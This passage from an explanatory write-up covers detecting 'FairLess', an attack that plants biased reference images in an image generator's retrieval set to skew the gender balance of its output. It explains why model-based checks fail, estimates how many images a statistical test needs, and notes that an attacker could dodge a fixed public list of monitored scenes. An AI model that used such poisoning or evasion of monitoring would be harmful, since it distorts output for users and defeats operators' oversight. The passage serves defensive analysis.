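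A better vision-language model wouldn't solve this. If it gave images of men a lower score, it would be treating gender as part of relevance, which is itself a bias. Comparing the generated image with the prompt also fails, because an image of a male doctor is a correct result for a prompt that asks for a doctor.

The operator has to count people across many images instead. In the earlier hypothetical example, one planted image of a man among four references raised the share of men in the output from 53% to 62%. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 250 images of the scene to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. If all the references showed men and the output were 88% men, about 13 images would be enough.

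FairLess can target any scene, so the operator has to repeat the test for each one. With 1,000 scenes, detecting the smaller shift requires 250,000 images, and the test would wrongly flag about 50 unaffected scenes. The test also needs a baseline from before the attack. An attacker who knew which scenes the operator checked could target others, so a fixed public list would offer little protection.

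Google avoids part of the problem by not allowing image searches for people. This should block a direct search for "a doctor", if Google counts that as a search for people. It may not block a search for "hospital ward" or "football stadium", where people also appear in the pictures.

Counting the people from each group works better on generated images than on stored ones. Altered pixels in a stored image can mislead a model that guesses the group of the person shown, but generators seem to lose such faint changes, so an attacker would have difficulty distorting a count of their output.
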